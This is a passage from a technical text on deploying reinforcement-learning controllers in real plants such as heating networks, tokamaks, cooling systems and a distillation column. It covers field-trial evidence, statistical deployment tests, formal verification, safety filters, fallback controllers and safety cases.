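Constant use of the store makes the network behave as if it held more water, so temperatures change more slowly and the policy is less likely to incur a penalty. But the policy did not exploit changing electricity prices, which is the main reason to have a controllable store. The penalty on switching devices on may also have encouraged constant use, because a store that never turns off may avoid that penalty however often it changes direction. Since the behaviour also appears in simulation, the developers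 could test each explanation there.

*Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* lets other researchers examine the trial. It contains results from simulation and the plant, along with runs of MPC and of a controller in which devices bid for heat in a small market.

### More accurate in simulation, less accurate on the machine

A policy can also improve in simulation but get worse on the plant. This happened on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a ring-shaped vessel that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes policies trained for TCV. Each policy sends voltages to 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller forms the plasma, then hands control of all the coils to the policy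 at a set time.

To prepare the policies for the real machine, Degrave and colleagues added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets to the simulator and varied the plasma properties they could not control. They also ended training runs whenever the plasma entered a state the simulator represents poorly, so the policies learned to avoid such states. In the first test on TCV, the plasma's boundary had a root-mean-square error of 0.75 cm, within the goal of 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of its test.

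*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it can be to train a policy to control a tokamak's plasma. In one task, the policy had to stretch the plasma, move it and then "divert" it, which means giving its boundary a corner called an X-point. The return rose smoothly to about 80 out of 100, stayed there for days and then climbed to nearly 100. On the plateau, the policy could hold and move the plasma but not divert it, so a developer who stopped training then would have had a policy that could not complete the task.

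The plateau lasted so long because the policy had to get through all the earlier phases and then try the right commands at the right moment. One simulated run of 10,000 steps took about five hours. Tracey and colleagues therefore started some runs in later phases, so the policy could practise them from the beginning of training. It then reached a return of 96 in about 10 hours instead of 40, averaged over three seeds.

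They also tried a stricter reward to make the policy more accurate. In a simple task that only required holding the plasma in place, this cut the boundary error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. They then applied it to the "snowflake", a shape in which the policy must create two X-points and bring them close together. The results are simulated averages over five training runs:

| Training for the snowflake | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) | Error in plasma current |
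|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.85% |
| Strict reward from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 | 6.14% |
| Standard reward, then strict | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.72% |
| Standard reward for longer | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50% |

The strict reward failed when used from the start of training because it gave an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from. With Tracey and colleagues' settings, an X-point 5 cm from its target scores about 0.1 out of 1 under the standard reward but only about 0.006 under the strict one. Reducing the error to 4 cm adds about 0.08 under the standard reward and 0.01 under the strict one. The total reward also depended mostly on whichever part of the task was going worst, so when the X-point error was large, progress on everything else barely raised the total. Once a policy could already make the shape, training with the strict reward more than halved its X-point error.

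The improvement in simulation did not always carry over to the machine. For the simple holding task, the strict reward cut the simulated boundary error from 0.35 to 0.18 cm. On TCV, the policy trained with the strict reward had an error of 0.86 cm, compared with 0.70 cm for the standard reward. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the stricter policy performed worse under those conditions. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so chance could also explain the difference.

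The snowflake policy was more accurate on TCV than its 2022 predecessor, with an X-point error of 1.74 cm compared with 3.66 cm. It reduced the distance between the two X-points from 34 cm to 6.7 cm. But the plasma then began to oscillate vertically with growing amplitude, and the policy lost control 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the loss of control, so it does not reflect the failure.

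Steady errors are another recurring problem. The 2022 policies held the plasma current slightly off target. Tracey and colleagues greatly reduced this error in simulation by giving the policy its average past error as an input, much as Song and colleagues did with their robot. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports that a policy controlling the plasma's rotation followed its targets on a real tokamak, but with lasting errors. Tracking was better in simulation, where the model had no actuator delays.

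*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) later applied the approach to the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, again with raw magnetic measurements as inputs. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) had a policy command DIII-D's coils directly in two manoeuvres that changed the plasma's shape. Their policy network also outputs an estimate of that shape, which engineers can compare with a separate reconstruction to see whether a strange command followed from a wrong estimate. They report an average boundary error of 2.01 cm in simulation, but their evidence from the machine is qualitative.

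### Learning from a cooling plant's own data

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, had no accurate simulator, so they trained the controller on data from the plants. Every five minutes, it chose up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run, and Trane's existing rule-based system applied them.

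The controller has no actor network. Ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 measurements that have to stay within limits. The program generates up to 100,000 candidate commands and rejects those likely to break a limit:

reject if μ + σ > limit

Here μ is the average of the networks' predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. If the water must stay below 45°F (7.2°C) and the average prediction is 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.8°F, the program rejects the command because the sum is 45.3°F. From the remaining commands, it usually picks the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and standard deviation. The networks learn from measured energy use, so bootstrapping cannot make them diverge.

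Training still produced networks that predicted energy use well but did not use the commands to do so. Most of the early data came from the rule-based system, which kept many settings the same, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load alone. The low prediction error hid this fault, which was serious because a controller has to predict what difference its commands make.

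Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one command at a time in a recorded situation and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy at a low load and less at a high load. They collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error on them as the main test for putting a new model into service. To pass this test, they cut the measurements used as inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different predictions different sets of inputs. Although there was about ten times as much data from the rule-based system, they discarded it because the learned controller's data contained more varied commands. They accepted that some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

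The controller sometimes produced no command. Facility managers had helped write 59 limits on its commands, and sometimes no command satisfied all of them. When that happened, the rule-based system took over while the engineers worked out which limits conflicted. The engineers also had to relax other limits after noticing that the rule-based system was taking actions forbidden to the learned controller.

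Some commands that looked wrong had a good explanation. The controller often made the cooling towers work harder than the rule-based system did. This used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers, which run more efficiently with colder condenser water. The controller also set a chiller to 47°F when the limit on the supply water was 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a setting of 47°F produced a reading of 45°F at the main sensor.

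Luo and colleagues count the 47°F setting as an improvement, and it does satisfy the limit as the plant measures it. But the controller's data showed only that the two sensors disagreed. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water really was at 47°F. The correction would also become wrong once a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, and the controller would need new data to adjust. An engineer who finds such an explanation should therefore also check the sensors.

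The evaluation was more careful than in most field trials. The learned controller and the rule-based system alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 13% less energy in the commercial building and 9% less on the campus. In the trial they describe in detail, it kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rule-based system did.

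These savings came from the whole system, which included hand-written rules for the number of chillers. Luo and colleagues could not test the parts separately, because each version would have needed its own long trial. Savings in one of the trials grew over time, which could reflect more data, software fixes or cooler weather. The controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads, so savings over a full year might be lower. But engineers had tuned the rule-based baseline before the trials, and savings over an untuned one might be higher.

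*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the work of Luo and colleagues as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. They say their algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, but the survey does not accept those data centres as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that reinforcement learning, rather than predictive control, runs them.

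### Operator review before autonomous control

The longest reported use of reinforcement learning is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company chose this column because conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem.

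ENEOS Materials and its supplier, Yokogawa, introduced the controller in stages. They built a simulator from plant data and trained a policy on it. Engineers then examined the policy's commands and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear. For the next six months, the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The policy then controlled the valves directly within rule-based limits, and operators could switch it off at any time.

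The policy ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over or any product falling outside specification. Over the following year, it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. ENEOS Materials says the policy has been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

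All of this comes from a talk by an ENEOS Materials manager at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The article cites no independent check of the steam saving, the 35-day run or the four years of service. It also doesn't explain how the company calculated the 40%, how often the rule-based limits changed a command, or how many recommendations the operators rejected. The continued use is still meaningful, because a company is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller on a production column for four years.

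In a six-month review with one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would see about 17,500 recommendations and could catch bad ones before they reach the plant. Good plant performance during the review is weaker evidence about the policy, because operators may have blocked its worst recommendations. The rejected recommendations would be more informative, especially if operators recorded their reasons. A six-month review also misses half the year's weather and may not include an emergency.

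Retraining a policy because nobody can explain it is cautious, but it can discard good behaviour. Under such a rule, the 47°F setting in the cooling plant would have led to retraining unless someone had thought to compare the sensors. The rule also favours policies that look sensible to engineers, which can still be wrong in conditions the engineers did not examine.

Yokogawa has taken a similar approach at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes training in a simulator, then a gradual rollout across the unit, with the plant's existing safety functions left in place. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power. These are company figures, with no stated trial length or method of comparison. The article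 also gives no test results for its claim that the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training.

*Towards Optimal District Heating Temperature Control in China with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a controller for heating buildings whose temperature command always stays within 3°C of an expert's choice. Its developers hoped this limit would make the controller more acceptable to the heating network's operator, but it also rules out improvements that need a larger departure from the expert's choice. They projected that one of their controllers would save 495 tonnes of CO₂ a season on a network with about 20,000 customers, but did not measure the saving on the network.

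Field tests in buildings have mostly been small. Most studies use simulations, but Luo and colleagues list three exceptions, which covered a single office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roles for reinforcement learning: tuning a PID controller, replacing it, working together with MPC, and choosing set points or schedules for existing controllers. They argue that developers must justify their choice, because each role needs different data, models and safeguards.

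### What a field report can show

Field reports are poor evidence of how often such projects succeed, because companies have little reason to report the ones they abandon. Suppose 30 companies try reinforcement learning, 20 give up during simulation, seven stop during operator review, and two of the remaining three publish their results. Readers would see two successes and no failures, although only one project in ten reached service. Nobody knows the real numbers, so this bias is inferred from companies' incentives rather than measured. The Darmstadt trial is especially useful because its developers published a poor result.

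A single case can still prove that something is possible. If the ENEOS Materials account is accurate, a learned policy can run a distillation column for years. Problems reported within a successful project are also fairly credible, since developers gain little by inventing them. The cooling networks made predictions without taking their own commands into account. This shows that a model can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still be useless for control, and other developers can check for the same fault.

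Short trials provide little evidence about rare events. If operators have to take over at random times with a constant average rate, 35 days without a takeover is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every 12 days. Four years without one would lower the highest compatible rate to about one every 16 months. The Darmstadt developers trained on seven-day episodes to capture weekly patterns in demand and prices, but the trial lasted only three days.

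Differences in starting conditions also matter more in a short trial. Suppose a heating network delivers 1,000 kWh a day and its store holds 100 kWh more at the start of one trial than at the start of another. That extra heat is 3.3% of the heat delivered over three days, but only 0.1% over 90 days. The two Darmstadt controllers differed in cost by 3.6% on the plant, and they started from different storage temperatures. Lademann and colleagues used cost per kilowatt-hour and similar measures to make the runs more comparable, but dividing by the heat delivered does not by itself remove the effect of extra stored heat. The difference in cost could therefore be due to the starting conditions. The 2.4 K gap in supply temperature is harder to explain that way.

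A field trial usually tests only one saved policy, so it cannot show how much results vary between training runs. Repeating the trial with ten policies would take ten times as long, so few plant owners would agree to it. Developers can at least train several policies in simulation and state how they chose the one they tested.

Conventional control also remained active in most of these cases, which makes it hard to credit or blame the policy alone:

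| Plant | What conventional control still did |
|---|---|
| Darmstadt heating network | Ran the pumps and valves, and took over outside the temperature limits |
| ENEOS Materials column | Kept commands within limits and could shut equipment down |
| Commercial cooling | Chose the number of chillers by rule, tracked the set points and took over when no command was allowed |
| TCV tokamak | Formed the plasma, then handed over all the coils |

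The tokamak gives the clearest evidence about a policy, because only the policy commands the coils after the handover. The Darmstadt results include any periods when the rule-based controller had taken over, and Lademann and colleagues do not report how long those lasted. If the rule-based controller ran for a tenth of the trial, the measured shortfall would partly reflect its performance. A log of every takeover and every altered command would let readers separate the policy's performance from the rule-based controller's.

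A fair comparison would also give a conventional controller the same limits, sensors and fallback. The 40% saving at ENEOS Materials is relative to operators who adjusted two valves by hand every 15 minutes. Some of that saving may come from automating the control, whatever the method. Only a trial of a well-tuned conventional controller on the same column would show how much of it depended on reinforcement learning.

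## Simulation tests and run-time limits for a trained controller

Suppose the tank controller's return rose and collapsed repeatedly throughout training, and the developer saved one policy from a period of high return and froze its weights. Because the weights no longer change, the policy can't collapse as it did during training. If it has no memory and no added randomness, it always sends the same command for the same inputs, so an engineer can test it as often as necessary. How the developer chose the policy still affects what some test results mean.

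### Scenarios and the zero-failure rule

The first test runs the policy under normal conditions, with ordinary changes of set point. Further tests add one difficulty at a time and then combine them:

| Condition | Example in the tank simulator | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors of 0.1 cm in the level reading | Chattering |
| Delay | Commands take effect several seconds late | Oscillation |
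| Drift | The reading slowly moves 1 cm away from the true level | The tank settles at the wrong level |
| Valve stiction | The valve sticks until the command has changed by 3 points, then jumps | Slow cycling around the set point |
| Rare disturbance | The outlet becomes blocked | Overflow |

If a policy fails in 1% of scenarios, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same formula applies to counts of failed training runs, but here each trial tests the same policy in a new random scenario. If one failure is allowed, supporting the same claim takes 473 trials.

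The result applies only to the mix of scenarios the engineer drew from. If six of the 300 trials include a sticking valve and all six succeed, the failure rate when the valve sticks could still be as high as 39%.

Failure rates can differ enough between trained policies for such a test to be useful. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, trained a policy for a simulated chemical reactor 20 times and tested each result in 10,000 runs. The failure rates ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%, with a mean of 8.42%. The best policy would have a 94% chance of completing a 300-trial test without a failure, and the second best, which failed in 2.25% of runs, would have about a 0.1% chance.

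Testing many policies weakens the rule. If a developer tests 20 policies that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 300 trials is 63%. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh scenarios corrects for this. A very large first test can also be enough. The best reactor policy failed only twice in 10,000 runs, so its failure rate is below about 0.1% even after correcting for its selection from 20 policies.

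### Searches that look for failures

Most random trials test conditions that the policy handles easily. A failure search uses earlier results to choose the next condition. For example, if the tank comes closer to overflowing as the delay rises from two seconds to four, the program tries five seconds next.

An engineer can replay a failure found by a search, identify its cause and add the failure to the tests for the next policy. If the search finds no failures, the zero-failure rule doesn't apply, because the program did not draw its trials at random. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) noted that most research on failure search dealt with conventional controllers and ignored the structure of neural networks.

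### How DEPLOY-RL approves or rejects a policy

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine a failure search with a statistical rule for deciding whether to put a policy into service. They first give each simulated run a deployability score:

score = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t/H)

Here v is the rate of limit violations, c measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, t is the recovery time and H is the length of the run. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. With v = 0.1, c = 0.2, t = 96 minutes and H = 480 minutes, the score is 0.85, so a policy can pass even though it sometimes breaks the plant's limits.

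The *deployment contract* defines the operating conditions expected at the plant. In the experiments, it was a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful scenarios. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from this mix.

#### The search

The program looks for the boundary between conditions where the policy succeeds and conditions where it fails. It starts with 50 simulated runs and fits a statistical model that gives an estimated score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested condition. It then simulates the condition with the highest priority, updates the model and repeats:

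priority = −|μ − 0.8| + 2σ + γw

The first term gives higher priority to conditions near the boundary, and the second to uncertain ones. The weight w is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. The following example compares two conditions, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and omits the scaling that the program applies to the first two terms. A common condition with an estimate of 0.82 and w = 2 has a priority of 1.18 when γ is 0.5. A rare condition exactly on the boundary, with w = 0.2, has a priority of only 0.3.

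Because w can reach 5, the last term of the formula can reach 10 and outweigh the other two, so the program may keep simulating common conditions that are clearly safe. In the experiments, however, removing the weighting raised the share of approved policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 8.2%.

#### Calibration and the decision

A neural network, trained on 200 policies, reads a summary of the search and predicts the policy's risk, p. To find out how far to trust this prediction, Jang and colleagues apply it to 500 other policies that they have already labelled safe or unsafe using fresh scenarios. The error is 0 for a safe policy and 1 − p for an unsafe one, so only underestimates of danger count. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The decision for a new policy is then:

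- deploy if p + q is at most 0.05
- reject if p is above 0.05
- abstain otherwise, and use a conventional controller

With q = 0.02, for instance, the rule deploys a policy with a predicted risk of 0.01, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.30.

The guarantee follows from how the errors rank by size. An approved policy that is unsafe must have a predicted risk of at most 0.05, so its error is at least 0.95, which is above q. At most 49 of the 500 calibration errors are above q. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 calibration policies, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds q is at most 50 in 501, or about 10%.

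#### Results on two simulators

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a papermaking simulator with 18 sensors and three actuators, and on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 commands. Averaged over both, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe (the "false-go rate"), compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in their main comparison, which used an ensemble of neural networks. DEPLOY-RL definitely approved or rejected 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for the ensemble.

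Only a second comparison includes a stronger alternative, which searches near the boundary without using the contract. When both methods gave definite answers for 85% of policies, the false-go rate was 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for the alternative, so the improvement is about a third rather than a half. DEPLOY-RL also needed fewer simulated runs per search, 152 compared with 185 for the alternative.

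#### What the guarantee covers

The 4.4% is a measurement of a different quantity from the one the guarantee limits. The guarantee is that at most 10% of all policies will be both approved and unsafe. If the rule approved 40% of policies, a quarter of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. If 8% of a developer's policies were unsafe, the rule could approve all of the developer's policies and still meet the guarantee.

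The guarantee also requires the new policy to resemble the calibration policies, which came from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 seeds. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as one way this assumption can fail. If a developer trains 20 policies and submits the one with the lowest predicted risk, that policy is more likely to be one whose danger the network underestimates. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to choose every calibration policy in the same way, which would take about 10,000 training runs.

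Testing the chosen policy directly takes far fewer simulations. If the policy fails in at most 16 of 500 fresh scenarios, its failure rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, however the developer chose it. Jang and colleagues recommend at least 500 scenarios just to label one calibration policy. For a plant owner with a single candidate policy, DEPLOY-RL's search is useful for finding failures, but the direct test gives stronger evidence about how often they occur.

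Both kinds of test depend on the contract. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, DEPLOY-RL's false-go rate rose to 7.2%. When they differed by 30%, the rate reached 19.4%, or 9.2% with repeated recalibration. Jang and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

Abstaining is not automatically safe either, so the fallback, a cautious form of MPC with tightened limits, needs its own tests. A similar controller without the extra tightening had a false-go rate of 11.2% in the same experiments.

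### Proofs about stability and reachable states

A formal proof can cover every starting state in a range, whereas tests check individual runs. One method, *reachability analysis*, calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach. Take the simple plant x′ = x + u with a gain of 0.5, and add a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step. If x starts anywhere between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.6 and 0.6 after one step and between −0.4 and 0.4 after two. The range keeps shrinking towards ±0.2, which proves that x never exceeds 1. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), the calculation can also run backwards from unsafe states to find the starting states that could lead to them.

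With a neural network in the loop, the tools usually calculate a set larger than the true one. A crude tool might ignore the link between x and u and allow any command between −0.5 and 0.5. Its range for x would be −1.6 to 1.6 after one step and would keep growing, even though the plant is stable. The tool then can't show whether the controller is safe.

*Lyapunov analysis* instead proves stability by finding a function that, like energy, is zero at the set point, is positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the plant moves. For the simple plant without a disturbance, x² works for any gain between 0 and 2. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a second neural network to serve as this function. Their program divides the range of states into regions where the function is linear, checks each region separately, and uses any violations as new training data. They also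 prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so with every known method the calculation time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

The table shows what these methods can handle. The reachability results come from the tool CORA in a 2025 competition (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

| Plant | Plant states | Hidden layers of the controller | Result |
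|---|---|---|---|
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 3 of 64 units | CORA: proved in 30 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 units | CORA: undecided after 100 seconds |
| Navigating robot, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | CORA: proved in 423 seconds |
| Navigating robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 units | CORA: proved in 2 seconds |
| Two-jointed robot arm | 4 | 4 of 64 units | Hyperlyve: stability proved in 3,194 seconds |

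The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of states. The docking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, looked stable in simulation, but the set CORA calculated grew too large to show whether it was. For the navigating robot, developers made the proof about 200 times faster by training the network on ranges of inputs instead of single points. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also builds the check into training, and reports tests on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

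An ordinary process controller may still be too large to verify. The policy that Spielberg and colleagues trained for the paper machine is larger than any in the table, and the Tennessee Eastman plant has 52 measurements. In the competition's next round, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026).

Stability proofs often leave out a small region around the set point, where the Lyapunov function decreases too slowly to check reliably. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, note that such a proof can show that the plant comes close to the set point but not that it settles there. They train the controller and the Lyapunov function together, so their method does not certify an already trained policy.

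#### When the plant model is wrong

A proof applies only to the equations, so it can miss the instability that a slightly stronger actuator causes in the simple plant at a gain of 1.9. An engineer can catch this by asking for a proof that covers a range of actuator strengths, such as 80% to 120% of the expected value. A gain of 1.9 correctly fails this test, while a gain of 0.5 passes because the error shrinks to 40% to 60% of its previous size at each step.

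Modelling a plant in discrete rather than continuous time can change the result. CORA proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement in continuous time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) converted the competition's plants to discrete-time models, and the pendulum no longer met the same requirement. None of the tools compared in the paper could decide the discrete-time version of the drone problem.

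Some proofs use a model learned from data. One problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) replaces a drone's equations with a small neural network fitted to them, so a proof covers only the fitted network. Engineers can repeat the check with several models to see whether the conclusion changes. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) repeated it for a car's cruise controller, using the original equations and two learned models.

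### Command limits and safety filters

Since neither tests nor proofs cover everything, engineers also restrict what the policy can do in service. The simplest restriction is a fixed limit, such as a maximum valve opening of 80%. It prevents extreme commands, but an opening of 60% may be safe when the tank is nearly empty and dangerous when it is nearly full.

With a rate limit of 5 percentage points a second, a fully open valve takes 20 seconds to close. If the fully open valve raises the level by 0.2 cm a second, the level rises another 2 cm while the valve closes, ignoring the outflow. The controller therefore has to start closing the valve at least 2 cm below the rim, unless emergency commands bypass the limit.

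A safety filter uses the plant's state to predict where a command would lead, and blocks or changes the command if the result would be unsafe. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) distinguishes filters that switch to a backup controller from filters that adjust the policy's command to keep the plant within a safe set. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does both. It searches for the nearest command that a trained critic rates as safe, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. The critic is a learned network, so its rating does not prove that a command is safe.

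#### The control-invariant-set study

Bo and colleagues used a filter based on a *control invariant set*. From any state in such a set, at least one command keeps the plant in the set at the next step. Their simulated reactor heats itself as it runs, and the controller sets the coolant temperature. The reactor has to stay between 345 and 355 K, with a reactant concentration between 0 and 1 mol/L. From some states within these limits, no coolant temperature can keep the reactor within the limits for long, so the control invariant set excludes those states.

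During the original training, Bo and colleagues started every episode inside the set and penalised the policy for leaving it. Policies trained this way failed in 8.42% of tests on average, compared with 34.30% for policies trained without using the set. Five times as much training cut these rates to 4.84% and 14.58%.

A safeguard was then added between one policy and the simulated reactor. Before each step, the safeguard used the reactor's equations to predict the next state. If the policy's command would take the reactor outside the set, the safeguard retrained the policy on that mistake and requested a new command. If a fixed number of attempts failed, it took a safe command from a backup table. The reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes.

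The retraining also improved the policy itself. Without the safeguard, the policy failed in 7.91% of tests before retraining and 0.02% afterwards. However, Bo and colleagues retrained only one policy, and one of the other 19 had reached a 0.02% failure rate without retraining. Both tests used the same 10,000 starting states, and they do not say whether the retraining episodes also used those states.

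The safeguard had a perfect record because it predicted the reactor's behaviour with the same equations that simulated the reactor. On a real plant, a prediction error could let an unsafe command through. Bo and colleagues suggest a more cautious set that allows for uncertainty, but did not test one. Retraining in service also changes the policy that the assessor examined. Setting the number of retraining attempts to zero keeps the policy frozen, and the backup table then handles every unsafe command.

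### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. If the filter always closes a tank's valve when the level nears the rim, the policy can always command a fully open valve and still earn a good return. Without the filter, the tank would overflow. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence but notes that it is harmless if the filter stays in place.

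The reactor policy probably improved under its safeguard because the program penalised it for its own unsafe commands, using their predicted results. Training a policy only on the results of the corrected commands would not teach it to avoid unsafe ones. The tank policy would similarly improve if its reward included a penalty each time the filter intervened.

Keeping the same filter in training and service avoids the mismatch. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the policy learns to choose commands that the filter rarely has to override. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. The proof assumes a filter that reliably keeps the plant safe, and it concerns the end result of learning, which a real training run may never reach. Engineers should therefore test the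 policy with and without its filter and count the interventions, because a filter that intervenes constantly is doing much of the controlling.

### Unfamiliar inputs and switching to a fallback

A monitor can also switch to a fallback controller when the policy's inputs look unlike its training data. Checking each measurement against its training range is easy but misses unusual combinations. In the double tank, for example, the training data may include an empty lower tank and a full upper tank, but never both at once. Another option is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, as Luo and colleagues did for cooling plants.

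An input's familiarity is an unreliable guide to its safety. For example, a level sensor stuck at 2 cm gives an ordinary reading while the tank overflows. Detecting that fault requires a second sensor or a check that the reading changes when the valve moves.

Frequent checks also cause false trips, in which the monitor takes control away from a policy that is working properly. With one check every two seconds, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces about four trips a day. Limiting them to one a year would require a rate of about one in 16 million. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false trips but slows the response, as it does for monitors of training. Too many false trips may lead operators to switch the monitor off.

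The handover itself can disturb the plant. Suppose the policy is holding the tank at its set point with the valve 60% open when a PID controller takes over. The level error is zero, and if the accumulated error is also zero, the PID's first command closes the valve. To avoid this jump, engineers set the accumulated error so that the PID's first command matches the current opening.

Repeated switching can be worse. If the fallback takes over at a level of 9 cm and returns control as soon as the level drops below 9 cm, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. This can destabilise a plant even if each controller is stable by itself. In an artificial plant with two errors, x and y, suppose that the controllers have these effects:

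- Controller A: x′ = 2y and y′ = 0
- Controller B: x′ = 0 and y′ = 2x

Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. But if B and A alternate, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, y becomes 2, then x becomes 4, and the error continues to quadruple every two steps.

Engineers can prevent rapid alternation between the policy and the fallback by returning control to the policy only when the level is below 8 cm, or after a minimum time. The fallback in Darmstadt took over when the temperature went outside fixed limits. Such limits must leave the fallback enough room to recover. Tests should therefore start the fallback from the states in which the policy is likely to leave the plant, including with the valve fully open and the level rising. A fallback that works well from the set point may still take over too late to prevent an overflow.

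## Safety cases, standards and the use of training records

The developer of the tank controller may now have test results, a stability proof, a rate limit and a fallback controller, each of which supports a different claim about the tank. A safety case combines them into one argument. It starts with a broad claim, such as "the tank will not overflow while this policy controls it", and divides it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly.

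Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The diagram has separate symbols for claims, evidence, context, assumptions, and the reasoning that links a claim to its parts. The context limits what the argument covers. If the owner raises the tank's highest set point from 8 to 10 cm, the old argument no longer applies, even though the policy has not changed.

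Slides from the security company NCC Group (2026) trace British safety cases to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Earlier law was a set of detailed rules that legislators added in response to events, and it lagged behind new technology. The 1974 Act set a goal without prescribing how to reach it, so companies had to justify their own methods. That approach suits learned controllers because engineers have little established practice to follow for them.

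### What "acceptably safe" means for a learning system

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed an early argument of this kind. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and four claims support it:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- It can change its configuration safely as it learns.
- If it can't, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
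- That state is itself safe.

They offer this structure and leave the evidence to later work. They were mainly concerned with systems that keep learning in service, so their behaviour may change over time. The tank's policy is frozen and can't reconfigure itself, so the claim about safe reconfiguration becomes a claim about retraining.

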